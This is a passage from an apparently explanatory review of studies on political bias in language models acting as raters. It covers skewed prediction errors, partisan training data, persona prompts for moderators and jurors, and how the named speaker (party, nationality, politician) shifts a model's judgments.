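This gap probably overstates the models' lean, because the published results supported the intervention side 57.7% of the time. A model that had learned only this rate, and guessed the intervention side's answer at random 57.7% of the time, would be right in 57.7% of the cases where that side is right and 42.3% of those where the market side is right, a gap of 15.4 points. The real models' answers were split in nearly the same way as the published results, with 59.5% of the answers that matched either side's expectation matching the intervention side's.

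Lee and colleagues have a second measure that largely avoids this problem. It compares the number of wrong answers that match the intervention side's expectation with the number that match the market side's:

$$B_{\text{dir}} = 100 \times \frac{\text{intervention-side errors} - \text{market-side errors}}{\text{all errors}}$$

A model scores +15 if, of its 200 errors, 90 match the intervention side's expectation, 60 match the market side's and 50 match neither. The guessing model makes about 214 errors in each direction, so it scores zero. The table shows both measures for six of the models.

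| Model | Accuracy when the intervention side is right | Accuracy when the market side is right | Gap (points) | Direction of errors ($B_{\text{dir}}$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +10.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 | −10.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 | −7.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1% | 75.5% | +1.6 | −3.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.5% | 58.2% | +17.3 | +12.5 |
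| Qwen3 8B | 75.5% | 55.3% | +20.3 | +16.9 |

Of the 20 models, 15 had errors that leaned toward intervention. The average score was +2.3 for the closed models, whose developers don't release them for download, and +7.3 for the open ones. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made more errors toward the market side, which doesn't fit the idea that all models lean left on economics. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 10 points, but its errors were almost evenly balanced. By this measure, several models have a real lean, though it is modest in most.

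Lee and colleagues also tested whether the market-side cases were harder. They matched 352 cases from each side by topic and difficulty, and the average gap fell only from 10.5 to 9.5 points. But the difficulty ratings came from GPT-5-mini, and a model might find a result harder to predict because it differs from what the model would have predicted. In the matched set, the number of models with intervention-leaning errors rose from 15 to 18. The uneven split could explain this too, because a model that had learned to predict intervention-side results more often would make more errors in that direction once the two sides were equal in number.

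The published answers aren't entirely free of politics either. Economists choose which questions to study, and journals choose which results to publish, so the 507 to 371 split may not reflect how often each side is right. Models also labeled what each side would expect. Two economics professors checked a sample of 126 labels, and one accepted 94% of them and the other 98%, but they were reviewing the models' labels, which is easier than producing their own.

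Whether the lean appears to come from the original training or from later tuning depends on the measure. Before tuning, Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 8B already had accuracy gaps of 11.5 and 9.9 points in the intervention side's favour, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that the asymmetry begins in the original training. But the base models' errors were nearly balanced in direction, with scores of −2.0 and +1.9 that rose to +9.6 and +16.9 after tuning. If the direction of errors is the better measure, most of the lean in these two models came from tuning, as it did in the opinion surveys that compared base and tuned models, though two models from one company are too few to show that this is typical.

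## Experiments that change the model's politics

An experiment can test whether political lean causes skewed verdicts by changing one model's politics and giving every version the same texts to judge. If one version catches 90 of 100 hateful posts and another catches 85, the difference can't come from the posts or their labels, which were the same for both. Comparing different models can't show that political lean is the cause, because the models also differ in size, training data and much else. For example, Llama 3.3 70B made more errors in favour of government intervention than Claude Opus 4.6 did, but it may simply be worse at economics.

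These experiments are weakest at the step that changes the model's politics. Training a model on right-wing news may give it right-wing views, but it also teaches the model the vocabulary and usual topics of that news. Telling a model to answer as a conservative may produce a stereotype of a conservative. The experiments can therefore show that a change affected the verdicts, but they leave some doubt about which part of the change was responsible.

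### Training on partisan news and Reddit posts

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023). It used RoBERTa, a 2019 model that predicts missing words and can't hold a conversation, so its figures are historical.

The researchers collected six sets of text of roughly equal size: left-wing, centrist and right-wing news, and posts from left-wing, non-political and right-wing Reddit forums. Each Reddit set contained about 800,000 to 950,000 posts. They used a classifier to remove text that looked hateful, so the models would learn mostly from ordinary political writing. They then continued training RoBERTa on each set separately, producing six versions of the model.

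The researchers used the Political Compass Test to check that the model's politics had changed. RoBERTa can't answer questions, so they had it fill the gap in "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "support" with those of words like "disagree" and "oppose". Training on left-wing text generally moved the model left, and training on right-wing text moved it right. Left-wing Reddit posts moved the social score especially far, from 2.97, on the authoritarian side, to −3.03, on the libertarian side. Most of the other shifts were small, and training for longer on more text did not push the model to the extremes. The versions differed only moderately in their politics, so we shouldn't expect very large differences in their verdicts.

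Feng and colleagues then turned the original RoBERTa and its four left-wing and right-wing versions into hate-speech detectors. They trained all five on the same 76,736 labelled examples with the same settings, and tested them on another 63,952. Overall accuracy was almost the same for all five, between 88.3% and 88.8%. The table shows the accuracy of the four left-wing and right-wing versions by the group each text targeted.

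| Target | Left news | Right news | Left Reddit | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.93 | 88.81 | 89.84 | 88.03 |
| Muslims | 89.98 | 88.68 | 89.90 | 89.26 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.19 | 88.91 | 89.96 | 88.43 |
| Jews | 89.85 | 89.74 | 89.50 | 89.00 |
| Asian people | 91.55 | 90.62 | 90.66 | 89.72 |
| Latino people | 91.28 | 89.97 | 91.15 | 89.31 |
| Women | 86.81 | 86.44 | 87.42 | 86.03 |
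| Christians | 87.82 | 89.62 | 87.65 | 87.65 |
| Men | 85.63 | 86.93 | 86.20 | 83.69 |
| White people | 86.22 | 86.35 | 85.13 | 86.86 |

The left-wing Reddit version was 1.8 points more accurate than the right-wing one on hate against Black people and 1.7 points less accurate on hate against White people. Each gap means about 18 extra mistakes per 1,000 posts. A moderator would probably never notice the difference, but the mistakes would add up on a large platform.

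Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models are better at detecting hate against minorities, and right-leaning models at detecting hate against dominant groups such as men and White people. The evidence on minorities is fairly consistent. For women and all six minority groups in the table, the left-wing version beat its right-wing counterpart, whether the training text came from news or Reddit. The right-wing versions were slightly worse overall, by 0.3 to 0.4 points, but many of the gaps for these groups are much larger.

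The evidence for the claim about dominant groups is weaker. Training on right-wing news improved detection of hate against Christians and men, but its advantage on hate against White people was only 0.13 points, less than the uncertainty in even the overall scores. The left-wing and right-wing Reddit versions tied on hate against Christians. The right-wing Reddit version also had the lowest score of the four on hate against men, at 83.69, although a simple political explanation would predict a high one.

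The researchers also trained the same five models to detect misinformation, using claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The right-wing versions were less accurate overall, at 86.5% for news and 86.0% for Reddit, compared with 88.6% and 87.8% for the left-wing versions and 88.8% for the original RoBERTa. Feng and colleagues report that the left-wing versions were stricter with misinformation from right-leaning outlets and less sensitive to it from outlets such as CNN and the *New York Times*, while the right-wing versions showed the opposite pattern.

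Two of their examples show this double standard. One text quotes Donald Trump claiming that crime was reaching record levels, and the other quotes Bernie Sanders claiming that people in Flint, Michigan, paid three times as much for poisoned water as he paid for clean water in Vermont. The dataset labels both as false. Both right-wing versions classified the Trump quote as true and the Sanders quote as false, while both left-wing versions did the reverse. The original RoBERTa classified both as false.

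The right-wing versions were less accurate overall, possibly because the right-wing text contained more false claims, which the model learned to accept. Another possible explanation is that PolitiFact's fact-checkers share some assumptions with left-leaning outlets, in which case training on those outlets would improve a model's score without making it better at recognizing the truth. Testing the versions against labels from a politically balanced panel would help separate these explanations.

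It is also unclear whether the models' opinions caused the differences by target. A model trained on many left-wing discussions of racism may recognize more coded insults against Black people because of what it has learned about them, rather than because of its values. Feng and colleagues come close to this explanation when they suggest training a detector of white supremacist content on text from communities that criticize white supremacy. It would also fit their finding that the versions worked better in combination than alone. The distinction may not matter to someone choosing a hate-speech detector, but it matters to anyone who wants to predict verdicts from survey answers, because two models with the same opinions could have been trained on very different material.

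Further training on any text, whatever its politics, might change a detector's accuracy a little. Feng and colleagues could have measured this effect using the versions trained on centrist news and non-political Reddit text, but in the detection tests they compared only the left-wing and right-wing versions with the original.

### Reward models trained to prefer the truth

Fulay and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. Instead of changing a model's politics to see what happened to its verdicts, they trained reward models to judge truth and looked for politics in the resulting scores, which favoured left-leaning statements in 11 of 12 cases. The 12 cases come from three sizes of Pythia, an open family of base models, and four sets of training data:

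- TruthfulQA, which contains questions that tend to draw false answers from language models
- FEVER, which contains claims about people and things, taken from Wikipedia
- SciQ, which contains science questions
- a new set of 4,000 simple truths and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini

The researchers made pairs of one true and one false response from each set and trained the model to score the true one higher. They repeated the training five times with different splits of the data, then had the models score the matched political statements. Larger models usually leaned further left.

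The lean varied considerably by topic. When the overall effect and the topic effects in the regression are added together, left-leaning statements about labour unions scored 0.23 points higher than right-leaning ones, but right-leaning statements scored 0.15 points higher on the death penalty and slightly higher on taxes. A general preference for the left can't easily explain this pattern.

Fulay and colleagues searched the training data for political material with keywords and checked the results by hand. About 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each of the other sets touched on politics, including 35 SciQ examples about climate change. They removed this material before training, so it can't be the direct cause of the model's political lean. But Pythia had already been trained on a large amount of text, and it could have learned there that, for example, scientific language and support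 for renewable energy often go together. Training it to reward scientific facts might then also raise its scores for statements about renewable energy.

Writing style is another possible explanation. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more negative words, for example, a reward model could learn to give both lower scores. The researchers tested this with a much simpler model that uses only runs of up to three words. Its lean resembled that of the larger models only on the data written by GPT-4 and Gemini, so single words and short phrases probably don't explain the other results. The test doesn't rule out tone or the structure of an argument, which the simpler model can't detect.

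The left-leaning and right-leaning statements may also be poorly matched. Fulay and colleagues had a small model, Gemma, classify them. On average, it gave the left-leaning statements an 81% probability of being liberal and the right-leaning ones a 65% probability of being conservative. Gemma may be worse at recognizing conservative writing, or GPT-3.5, which wrote the statements, may be worse at producing it. In one pair, the left-leaning statement says that LGBTQ+ people should have the same rights as other citizens. The right-leaning one says that marriage should be between a man and a woman and adds that LGBTQ+ rights undermine traditional values. Many conservatives would choose a different argument, and a model trained to prefer true statements may rate this one lower because of the added claim.

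The experiment's biggest gap is that it has no comparison group. All 12 models learned to prefer truth, so we can't tell whether training them to prefer something else, such as politeness, would have produced the same lean. The public reward models, which had learned from human preferences instead, also leaned left. Training for truth therefore doesn't seem to prevent a left lean, but the experiment can't show that it causes one. The researchers leave open whether other training goals would produce more or less bias.

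### Personas as content moderators

Persona prompts take much less compute than further training, but it can be hard to tell whether a persona has worked. Debevc and colleagues found that most models did not become more authoritarian when told to be authoritarian left-wingers, although larger models showed greater differences between personas.

Civelli and colleagues tested their personas before using them. They started with 200,000 computer-generated descriptions of people and had each of six models take the Political Compass Test as each person. For each model, they chose 100 personas from each corner of the compass, favouring those with the most extreme and consistent positions. They also chose 200 personas from the far economic left and 200 from the far economic right. A persona therefore counted as left-wing if the model gave left-wing answers when playing it, whatever the description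 said.

Overall accuracy in detecting hate speech was almost the same with a persona as without one. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy was 78.0% without a persona and averaged 78.3% with one. For Qwen2.5 32B, the figures were 80.8% and 81.3%.

The share of statements that the models flagged changed more, but a persona's economic position alone was a poor guide to that share. Llama flagged 31.5% of statements under authoritarian-right personas, 34.7% under authoritarian-left, 35.2% under libertarian-right and 36.7% under libertarian-left ones, so the social axis mattered at least as much as the economic one. Qwen flagged the least under authoritarian-left personas, though only slightly less than under libertarian-right ones.

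The personas' positions on the compass also affected how closely their verdicts agreed. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average kappa was 0.88 between two personas from the same corner and 0.84 between personas from different corners. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was only 0.01. The averages are so high partly because the personas all agreed on most of the 10,000 statements.

The effect was much larger on political content. Civelli and colleagues gave the models 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups. Human labellers had marked all of them as hateful. On these posts, Llama 3.1 70B's kappa was 0.58 within a political side and 0.41 between sides. The table shows the percentage of posts that the two Llama models flagged.

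| Group attacked | 8B, left persona | 8B, right persona | 70B, left persona | 70B, right persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66.4 | 47.9 | 69.6 | 51.0 |
| Communists | 65.0 | 43.0 | 68.8 | 55.0 |
| Democrats | 54.8 | 41.5 | 64.9 | 49.0 |
| Left-wingers | 60.5 | 42.0 | 61.2 | 41.4 |
| Right-wingers | 56.6 | 42.5 | 63.1 | 75.9 |
| Republicans | 51.2 | 40.6 | 55.5 | 68.0 |
| Conservatives | 56.2 | 42.0 | 53.9 | 61.6 |

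With a left-wing persona, the smaller model flagged more attacks on every group, including Republicans. The larger model flagged more attacks on its persona's side, whether left or right, and so did Qwen2.5 32B. Civelli and colleagues call this defensive bias and suggest that it is stronger in larger models, although three models from two families are not enough to establish a trend.

They summarize each comparison as an odds ratio. The odds of a flag are the probability of a flag divided by the probability of no flag. For attacks on Republicans, the ratio of Llama 3.1 70B's odds under left-wing personas to its odds under right-wing ones is

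$$\frac{0.555 / 0.445}{0.680 / 0.320} \approx 0.59$$

A ratio below 1 means that left-wing personas were less likely to flag the attacks. For attacks on Democrats, the ratio was 1.93.

Under left-wing personas, Llama 3.1 70B flagged 9 points more of the attacks on Democrats than of those on Republicans. That gap alone doesn't establish skew, because the posts were not matched and the attacks on Democrats may have been more blatant. The reversal under right-wing personas is more informative because the posts were the same. Every post was labeled hateful, so flagging more posts always improved the score. The test therefore can't show whether a persona would also make the model wrongly flag harmless criticism of the persona's own side.

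### Personas as jurors

Left-wing personas are not always stricter. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) had 20 language models act as jurors in 500 invented American criminal cases. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, which a practising lawyer reviewed, and 12 juror profiles with political scores spread evenly from −5 (most conservative) to +5 (most liberal). Each juror read a case and either acquitted the defendant or chose the most serious charge that the evidence supported.

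Wu compared about 432,000 decisions on a severity scale from 0 to 15, where 0 means not guilty, scores up to 5 are misdemeanours, and higher scores are felonies. Across the models, conservative jurors gave more severe verdicts than neutral ones, and liberal jurors were the most lenient. Strong conservatives always had the highest average severity, and strong liberals usually had the lowest.

Left-wing personas were more lenient toward criminal defendants, but in Civelli and colleagues' general test, the libertarian-left personas flagged the most hate speech. A persona's politics seem to affect how a model applies a particular criterion, not how strict it is in general. If a model's own lean works the same way, shifting all its scores by a fixed amount would not correct for it.

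Wu also tested whether jurors favoured defendants like themselves. GPT-5.4 and a reviewer trained in sociology scored each defendant's background from −5 (more likely to win sympathy from conservatives) to +5 (more likely to win sympathy from liberals). The fit between a defendant and a juror is this score multiplied by the juror's political score. For example, a defendant with a score of +4 has a fit of 12 with a liberal juror who scores +3 and −12 with a conservative juror who scores −3.

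In one version of each case, the defendant also made an emotional statement to the court. Adding the statement left the verdict unchanged about 70–85% of the time. When it had an effect, it tended to help the defendant more in most of the models if the juror's background fit was high. Fit was a more consistent influence than the statement's emotional force or remorse. As in the moderation study, the models seem to have been more lenient toward their persona's own side.

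Wu compares these results to research on human jurors, in which conservatives have also been more likely to convict. The similarity could mean that the models simulate people well or that they repeat a familiar stereotype. Some of the prompts may have encouraged the stereotype by hinting at the verdict. One sample profile describes a liberal law-firm assistant who attended Black Lives Matter protests and is likely to emphasize defendants' rights.

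### From altered politics to ordinary verdicts

Persona experiments are weak evidence about how a model judges when it has no persona. A model with no political lean could show large persona effects because it is good at playing roles, and a model with a strong lean could show none because it ignores the instruction. Personas separated more clearly in larger models, which fits the first possibility. In the jury study, even the neutral verdicts came from a persona, because the model still had a profile to follow when the juror's political score was 0.

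These experiments are more useful for finding out which verdicts depend on politics. Llama 3.1 70B flagged similar shares of ordinary hate-speech examples under every persona, differing by only about 5 percentage points even between the most extreme corners of the political compass. On attacks against political groups, the differences between left-wing and right-wing personas ranged from about 8 to 20 points. If a model's usual lean acts like a mild version of a left-wing persona, its skew should be small in general moderation and larger when the target is a party or political movement.

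A researcher could easily test that "if" by giving the model the same political posts without a persona and checking whether the results were closer to those of the left-wing or right-wing personas. Civelli and colleagues' comparison of political targets includes only the two sets of personas. A model's usual behaviour may also be partly a role. In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, one sentence about the asker could reverse a model's lean, which suggests that there may be no sharp difference between usual behaviour and playing a role.

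Training experiments address the question more directly because the altered model behaves differently without being instructed to. Feng and colleagues' results make it plausible that political differences in training data can change a detector's accuracy by one or two points. But their detectors learned to identify hate speech from tens of thousands of labelled examples, while a modern rater may receive only a short rubric. If the labels corrected some of the effects of the partisan text, a modern rater might be more skewed. On the other hand, modern models follow written definitions far better than RoBERTa could, so their politics might affect their ratings less.

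A newer method changes a model's internal activity while it is running. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a direction in the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B that separates Republican from Democratic text. Given one tweet from each party, a score based on this direction would rank them correctly about 94.5% of the time. Strengthening or removing the component along this direction while the model was writing changed what it wrote. The method needs neither a persona nor new training text, so it could be a cleaner way to alter a rater's politics. But Tam measured its effects on writing, and a model could sound more or less partisan without judging differently.

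*From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) compared the verdicts of base models from six families with those of the versions their developers had tuned, using 1,792 claims that PolitiFact had checked. It studied bias by social class, not politics. AlDahoul and Zaki attributed each claim to a randomly generated poster and tested whether the models were more likely to call it false when the poster had a lower-status job, such as line cook, than a higher-status one, such as accountant or executive.

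In most of the model families, tuning did not produce this kind of doubt. It appeared in two models tuned with versions of Tülu-3, an open training recipe, and the effect was less than one percentage point. One of them started from the same base model as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, but Meta's own tuning did not have the effect. In a separate test of seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, none doubted people in lower-status jobs more.

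AlDahoul and Zaki also included details that should have no bearing on truth, such as the poster's star sign and favourite colour. Tuning changed the models' reactions to these details too, so the researchers counted an effect of the poster's job only if it was larger than these changes. A similar check would help in political experiments, where a difference of one or two points can look meaningful just because it fits expectations.

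If politics works like social class, tuning could shift two models' survey answers to the left but change the verdicts of only one. A researcher could test this with the same design, by giving the base and tuned versions of a model the same matched left-wing and right-wing texts and measuring how much tuning changes the gap between the scores for each side. Even the base models in this study answered in the right format when the prompt included four worked examples, so they could be tested this way.

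## Experiments that change only the named speaker

AlDahoul and Zaki changed a poster's job but kept the claim the same. Other researchers have done the same with parties, nationalities and individual politicians. A model rates a statement with no author, then rates the same words with a name attached. A systematic change in the rating must come from the name. That change isn't always a mistake, because knowing who is speaking sometimes helps a reader understand a sentence.

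### Party names on Austrian manifestos

The best-known experiment of this kind was first run with human raters. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) took 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos and removed the party names. For each of ten coders, they randomly assigned every statement one of four party names or none. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" could become a statement by "We Greens". The coders labelled each statement as positive about immigration and multiculturalism, negative, or neutral or unclear. They gave more positive labels when statements were attributed to the left-wing Greens and more negative ones when they were attributed to the far-right FPÖ. The names of the centre-left SPÖ and the centre-right ÖVP had no detectable effect.

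Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model labelled all 200 statements ten times with each cue and ten times without one, and the researchers kept the most common of each set of ten labels. The Green cue raised the probability of a positive label by 13.9 percentage points, and the SPÖ cue by 6.7. The FPÖ cue raised the probability of a negative label by 17.2 points. These models are now old, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

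The figures come from an ordered logistic regression, which gives each cue a coefficient $\beta$. A positive coefficient means that the cue pushes labels toward "positive". If $c$ is the cut-off between "negative" and "neutral", then

$$P(\text{negative}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta - c}}$$

Here $c$ is −0.73. The probability is about 33% without a cue ($\beta$ = 0) and about 50% with the FPÖ cue ($\beta$ = −0.72). The table shows the coefficients for people and for the four models together.

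| Party cue | People, allowing for differences between statements | Models, allowing for differences between statements | Models, without that allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | 1.06 | 2.19 | 0.56 |
| SPÖ (centre-left) | 0.00 | 1.03 | 0.27 |
| ÖVP (centre-right) | −0.09 | −0.37 | −0.09 |
| FPÖ (far right) | −0.80 | −2.77 | −0.72 |

The ÖVP's effect on the models is statistically significant only in the analysis that allows for differences between statements. That analysis suits the experiment better, because every model saw every statement under every cue, so the effect is probably real but small. But the effect is weak evidence that the models differ from people, because the human estimate for the ÖVP has a standard error of 0.20. The ten coders could have reacted as strongly as the models did without the experiment detecting it. The difference between models and people is much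 clearer for the SPÖ.

The choice of analysis also affects how the effect sizes compare. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers used the same method for models and people, the Green cue raised the probability of a positive label by 45.6 percentage points for the models and 22 for people. The 45.6 figure is far above 13.9 because it describes a typical statement, which the models would probably have labelled neutral without a cue. The 13.9 figure is an average over all the statements, including many so clear that a party name makes little difference.

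The models therefore seem to have reacted about twice as strongly as people, although the labels people gave may be less consistent, which would weaken any measured effect. Models may not react more strongly than people to every kind of label. *Label Over Logic?* (2026), which studied judgments of faulty reasoning in comments on the news, reports that labels about human or AI authorship biased people more than models.

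In *LLMs as annotators*, the published version of the study, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) also told the models to ignore the party. The party cues still affected the models' labels, so researchers can't assume that a model will disregard the speaker when told to. The Green and SPÖ cues pushed the labels slightly further toward "positive" than they had under the original instructions.

A cue can also change how well a model appears to perform. GPT-4o's agreement with the human coders (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.68 on statements attributed to the SPÖ and 0.37 on statements attributed to the FPÖ. Someone who validated the model on social-democratic texts would have trusted its labels for far-right texts too much.

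### Statements from "a person from China"

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, varied nationality instead of party. Four models, o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral, wrote 4,800 statements on 24 topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no information about the source. The others attributed the statement to a person, to someone from France, China or the United States, or to a language model.

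When no source was named, average agreement was above 90% for nearly every combination of models. When the statements were attributed to "a person from China", agreement fell in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, developed by a Chinese company, had the largest drop, at 6.2 points across all topics and 24.4 points on politics and international relations. On those topics, Grok 2's agreement fell by 14.2 points and o3-mini's by only 2.6. Mistral's fell by 4.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

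One statement was that the world should recognize Taiwan as an independent state. DeepSeek Reasoner gave it 85% when the named author was "a person" and 0% when it was "a person from China". Its written reasoning was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China Principle, under which Taiwan is part of China.

Germani and Spitale call the pattern anti-Chinese bias. Loi suggests a narrower explanation, that the model reacted to a mismatch between the speaker and the position. Anti-Chinese bias should lower the model's agreement whatever a Chinese speaker says, while a mismatch should lower it only when the speaker says something unexpected. The results on Gaza favour Loi's explanation, because DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements about that war when they were attributed to a Chinese person (by 1.2 points) and slightly less when they were attributed to an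 American (by 1.5 points). But the experiment didn't pair each nationality with matched statements for and against a position, so it can't settle which explanation is right.

### Posts by three Spanish leaders

In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of individual politicians' names ahead of Spain's general election of 29 November 2026. They collected 1,075 posts on X by Socialist prime minister Pedro Sánchez, Alberto Núñez Feijóo of the centre-right PP and Santiago Abascal of the radical-right VOX. They replaced the leaders' and parties' names with placeholders and showed each post four times, once without an author and once under each leader's name, regardless of who had written it.

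One model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, judged the posts while playing 791 personas. The descriptions gave each persona's biography and values but no political label. In a separate conversation, each persona placed itself on a left–right scale from 1 to 10. The table shows how much each name changed support for a post, on a scale from −1 (reject) to +1 (support).

| Personas | Sánchez | Feijóo | Abascal |
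|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.047 | −0.116 | −0.288 |
| Centre | −0.123 | −0.121 | −0.195 |
| Right | −0.129 | −0.049 | −0.072 |

Every name reduced average support. Abascal's reduced it by 0.19, about twice as much as the others (0.10 each). Most individual answers didn't change. Posts about corruption lost support under every name, even among personas on the leader's own side, but Sánchez's name slightly increased support for posts about the economy among left-wing personas.

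Besides support, which is not a judgment of bias or harm, the model rated how offensive each post was. Adding a leader's name raised the average offensiveness score for all three leaders on all four topics. If a moderation system worked the same way, it would treat a politician's post more harshly than the same post by an unknown user.

Some combinations of post and name were implausible, such as a post that speaks for the government under an opposition leader's name. A keyword search flagged 46% of the posts as implausible under at least one of the names. Support dropped more for the implausible combinations (0.15 to 0.23) than for posts under their true author's name (0.07 to 0.09). The comparison is rough because the posts were different, but part of the effect may be a reaction to a mismatch, as in the Taiwan example.

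### When a name is evidence about meaning

One defence of these models is that it is sensible to consider who is speaking when interpreting a statement. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants." From the Greens this probably means helping immigrants, and from the FPÖ it probably means reducing their number. Someone who ignores the speaker has to call the sentence unclear, even though most Austrians would know what each party meant. Hiding names from a rater might reduce bias, but it also removes this information.

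Bayes' rule shows how much difference a name should make. In a simple version,

$$\frac{P(\text{pos} \mid \text{text, party})}{P(\text{neg} \mid \text{text, party})} = \frac{P(\text{text} \mid \text{pos})}{P(\text{text} \mid \text{neg})} \times \frac{P(\text{pos} \mid \text{party})}{P(\text{neg} \mid \text{party})}$$

Suppose that, leaving neutral statements aside, 90% of the Greens' statements on immigration are positive and 10% of the FPÖ's are. A vague sentence fits both meanings equally well, so the first ratio on the right is 1, and the sentence has a 90% chance of being positive if it comes from the Greens and a 10% chance if it comes from the FPÖ. A promise to help immigrants train as teachers is clearer. If its wording is 50 times as likely when the intended meaning is positive as when it is negative, then even from the FPÖ the odds that it is positive are $50 \times 1/9 \approx 5.6$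 to 1, or about 85%. A rater that reasons well should therefore use the party to label vague sentences, but should rarely change its label for a clear sentence because of the party.

The Austrian results partly fit this rule. Labels that had been neutral without a party name changed most. With the SPÖ's name, GPT-4o changed 18% of its neutral labels to positive and none to negative. The models' labels did not differ systematically between parties on 200 statements about less divisive subjects, where readers have weaker expectations about what each party thinks.

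Other results don't fit as well. The OpenAI models were more likely than people to change a positive label to neutral when the FPÖ was named, although those statements had seemed positive without the name. The "neutral or unclear" category also combines vague statements with clearly neutral ones. For example, all the raters agreed that a statement distinguishing the right to asylum from ordinary immigration was neutral. That statement isn't vague, so a party name gives little reason to relabel it. The experiment doesn't show how many of the changed labels were for clearly neutral statements.

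Even a sound inference about a party can spoil a measurement. A political scientist who wants to know whether the FPÖ has softened its position on immigration needs labels that depend on the party's new statements. If the model interprets vague sentences using its existing associations with the party, it will tend to report the old position. The Spanish study shows how quickly such associations can go out of date. The right-wing personas ranked the three leaders in the same order as right-wing respondents did in every monthly national survey from April 2022 to December 2024. The rankings matched in only 4 of the 20 surveys after that, as right-wing voters warmed to Abascal. Yeste and colleagues note that the model's training data ends in June 2024, though they can't prove that this is the cause.

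The defence doesn't work for the Taiwan statement, because the statement's meaning was already clear. Attributing it to a Chinese author doesn't weaken the case for independence. At most, the author's nationality is a reason to doubt that the attribution is genuine, which is a different question from whether to agree with the statement.

### Loi's proposal for using sources

In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi identifies confusion between these questions as the main problem. He argues that developers should give models explicit, public rules about when a source matters, much as some companies already give them written principles about harm. A rater should separately assess the quality of the argument, the credibility of the source on that subject, and the likelihood that the source really made the argument. Doubt about one should change the assessment of the others only if the rater can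 state the connection.

How much the source matters then depends on whether a reader can check the claim. Anyone can inspect a mathematical proof, so its author is irrelevant. A report of what happened inside an institution is testimony, so a reader has good reason to ask how the speaker knows and what they gain by saying it. A statement against the speaker's own interest, such as a politician's criticism of their own party, may deserve more trust. Many texts mix the two kinds of claim, so a rater would have to separate the claims and identify which parts of its assessment depend on the source.

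Loi's evidence suggests that current models have no consistent rule of this kind. In an exploratory audit, Claude Sonnet 4 scored the strength of arguments about Germany's debt brake, a constitutional limit on government borrowing. An argument for keeping the limit fell from 0.65 with no politician named to 0.60 when attributed to a leader of the Social Democrats, because the position seemed inconsistent with her party's usual views. An argument for reforming it rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when attributed to Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative, because his apparent change of mind made the case more convincing. However, the audit presented the sources one after another in the same conversation, so their order could also have affected the scores.

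A later experiment, whose design Loi registered in advance, avoided that problem by asking for each rating separately. It paired opposing arguments with different sources. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument about AI policy an average of 0.359 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.639 when it was attributed to College Republicans. A civil-rights argument averaged 0.742 with CODEPINK as the source and 0.721 with College Republicans. A general bias against CODEPINK would have lowered both of its scores, so the ratings seem to have depended on the combination of source and argument.

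The mismatch explanation has limits, because the sources also differ in familiarity and knowledge of the subject, and one pair of German sources from the same side of the debate also got different treatment. GPT-4o showed almost no effect of this kind, although it had reacted strongly to the Austrian party names. Perhaps it uses the speaker more to interpret a text than to judge the quality of an argument, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

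*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that attribution mattered much less in newer models, in an experiment where the source of a moral view could be the model being tested. The results for GPT-6 Sol show that attribution still has an effect when the sources are political.

Separating the three assessments would make it much easier to see why a score changed. But the models would have to return more than the single number that most users ask for, and they might not keep the assessments separate, since party cues still affected their ratings after they were told to ignore those cues.

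A more serious difficulty is that outsiders would struggle to tell a principled difference in treatment from a partisan one. Loi wants models to judge in context how much a speaker risks by taking an unexpected position. He accepts that this risk may differ between left and right, and that two systems following the same rules may reach different verdicts. This may be acceptable for testimony that nobody can check. But a platform deciding whether a post breaks a rule about wording would do better to ignore the speaker unless the meaning is unclear, because users can at least test whether it does so consistently.

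### Cues and the model's own lean

These experiments concern the speaker, one of the four routes by which political lean could enter a verdict. They show that a name alone can change a rating, but the change need not come from the model's own politics. A model could learn from ordinary news coverage that the Greens favour immigration and the FPÖ opposes it, and would then label their statements differently even if its own survey answers were centrist. "Negative about immigration" is also a description that many FPÖ voters would accept. A simple preference for its own side also can't explain DeepSeek Reasoner's treatment of Chinese speakers.

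A cue can also produce errors that favour neither side. Yeste and colleagues cite a study by Park and Kim in which naming a news outlet shifted a model's rating of an unchanged article toward the outlet's known leaning. Such a model would rate a neutral article too far left under a left-leaning outlet's name and too far right under a right-leaning outlet's name. Its ratings would be wrong, but they would be skewed under the swap standard only if the shift were larger, or the penalty harsher, for one side.

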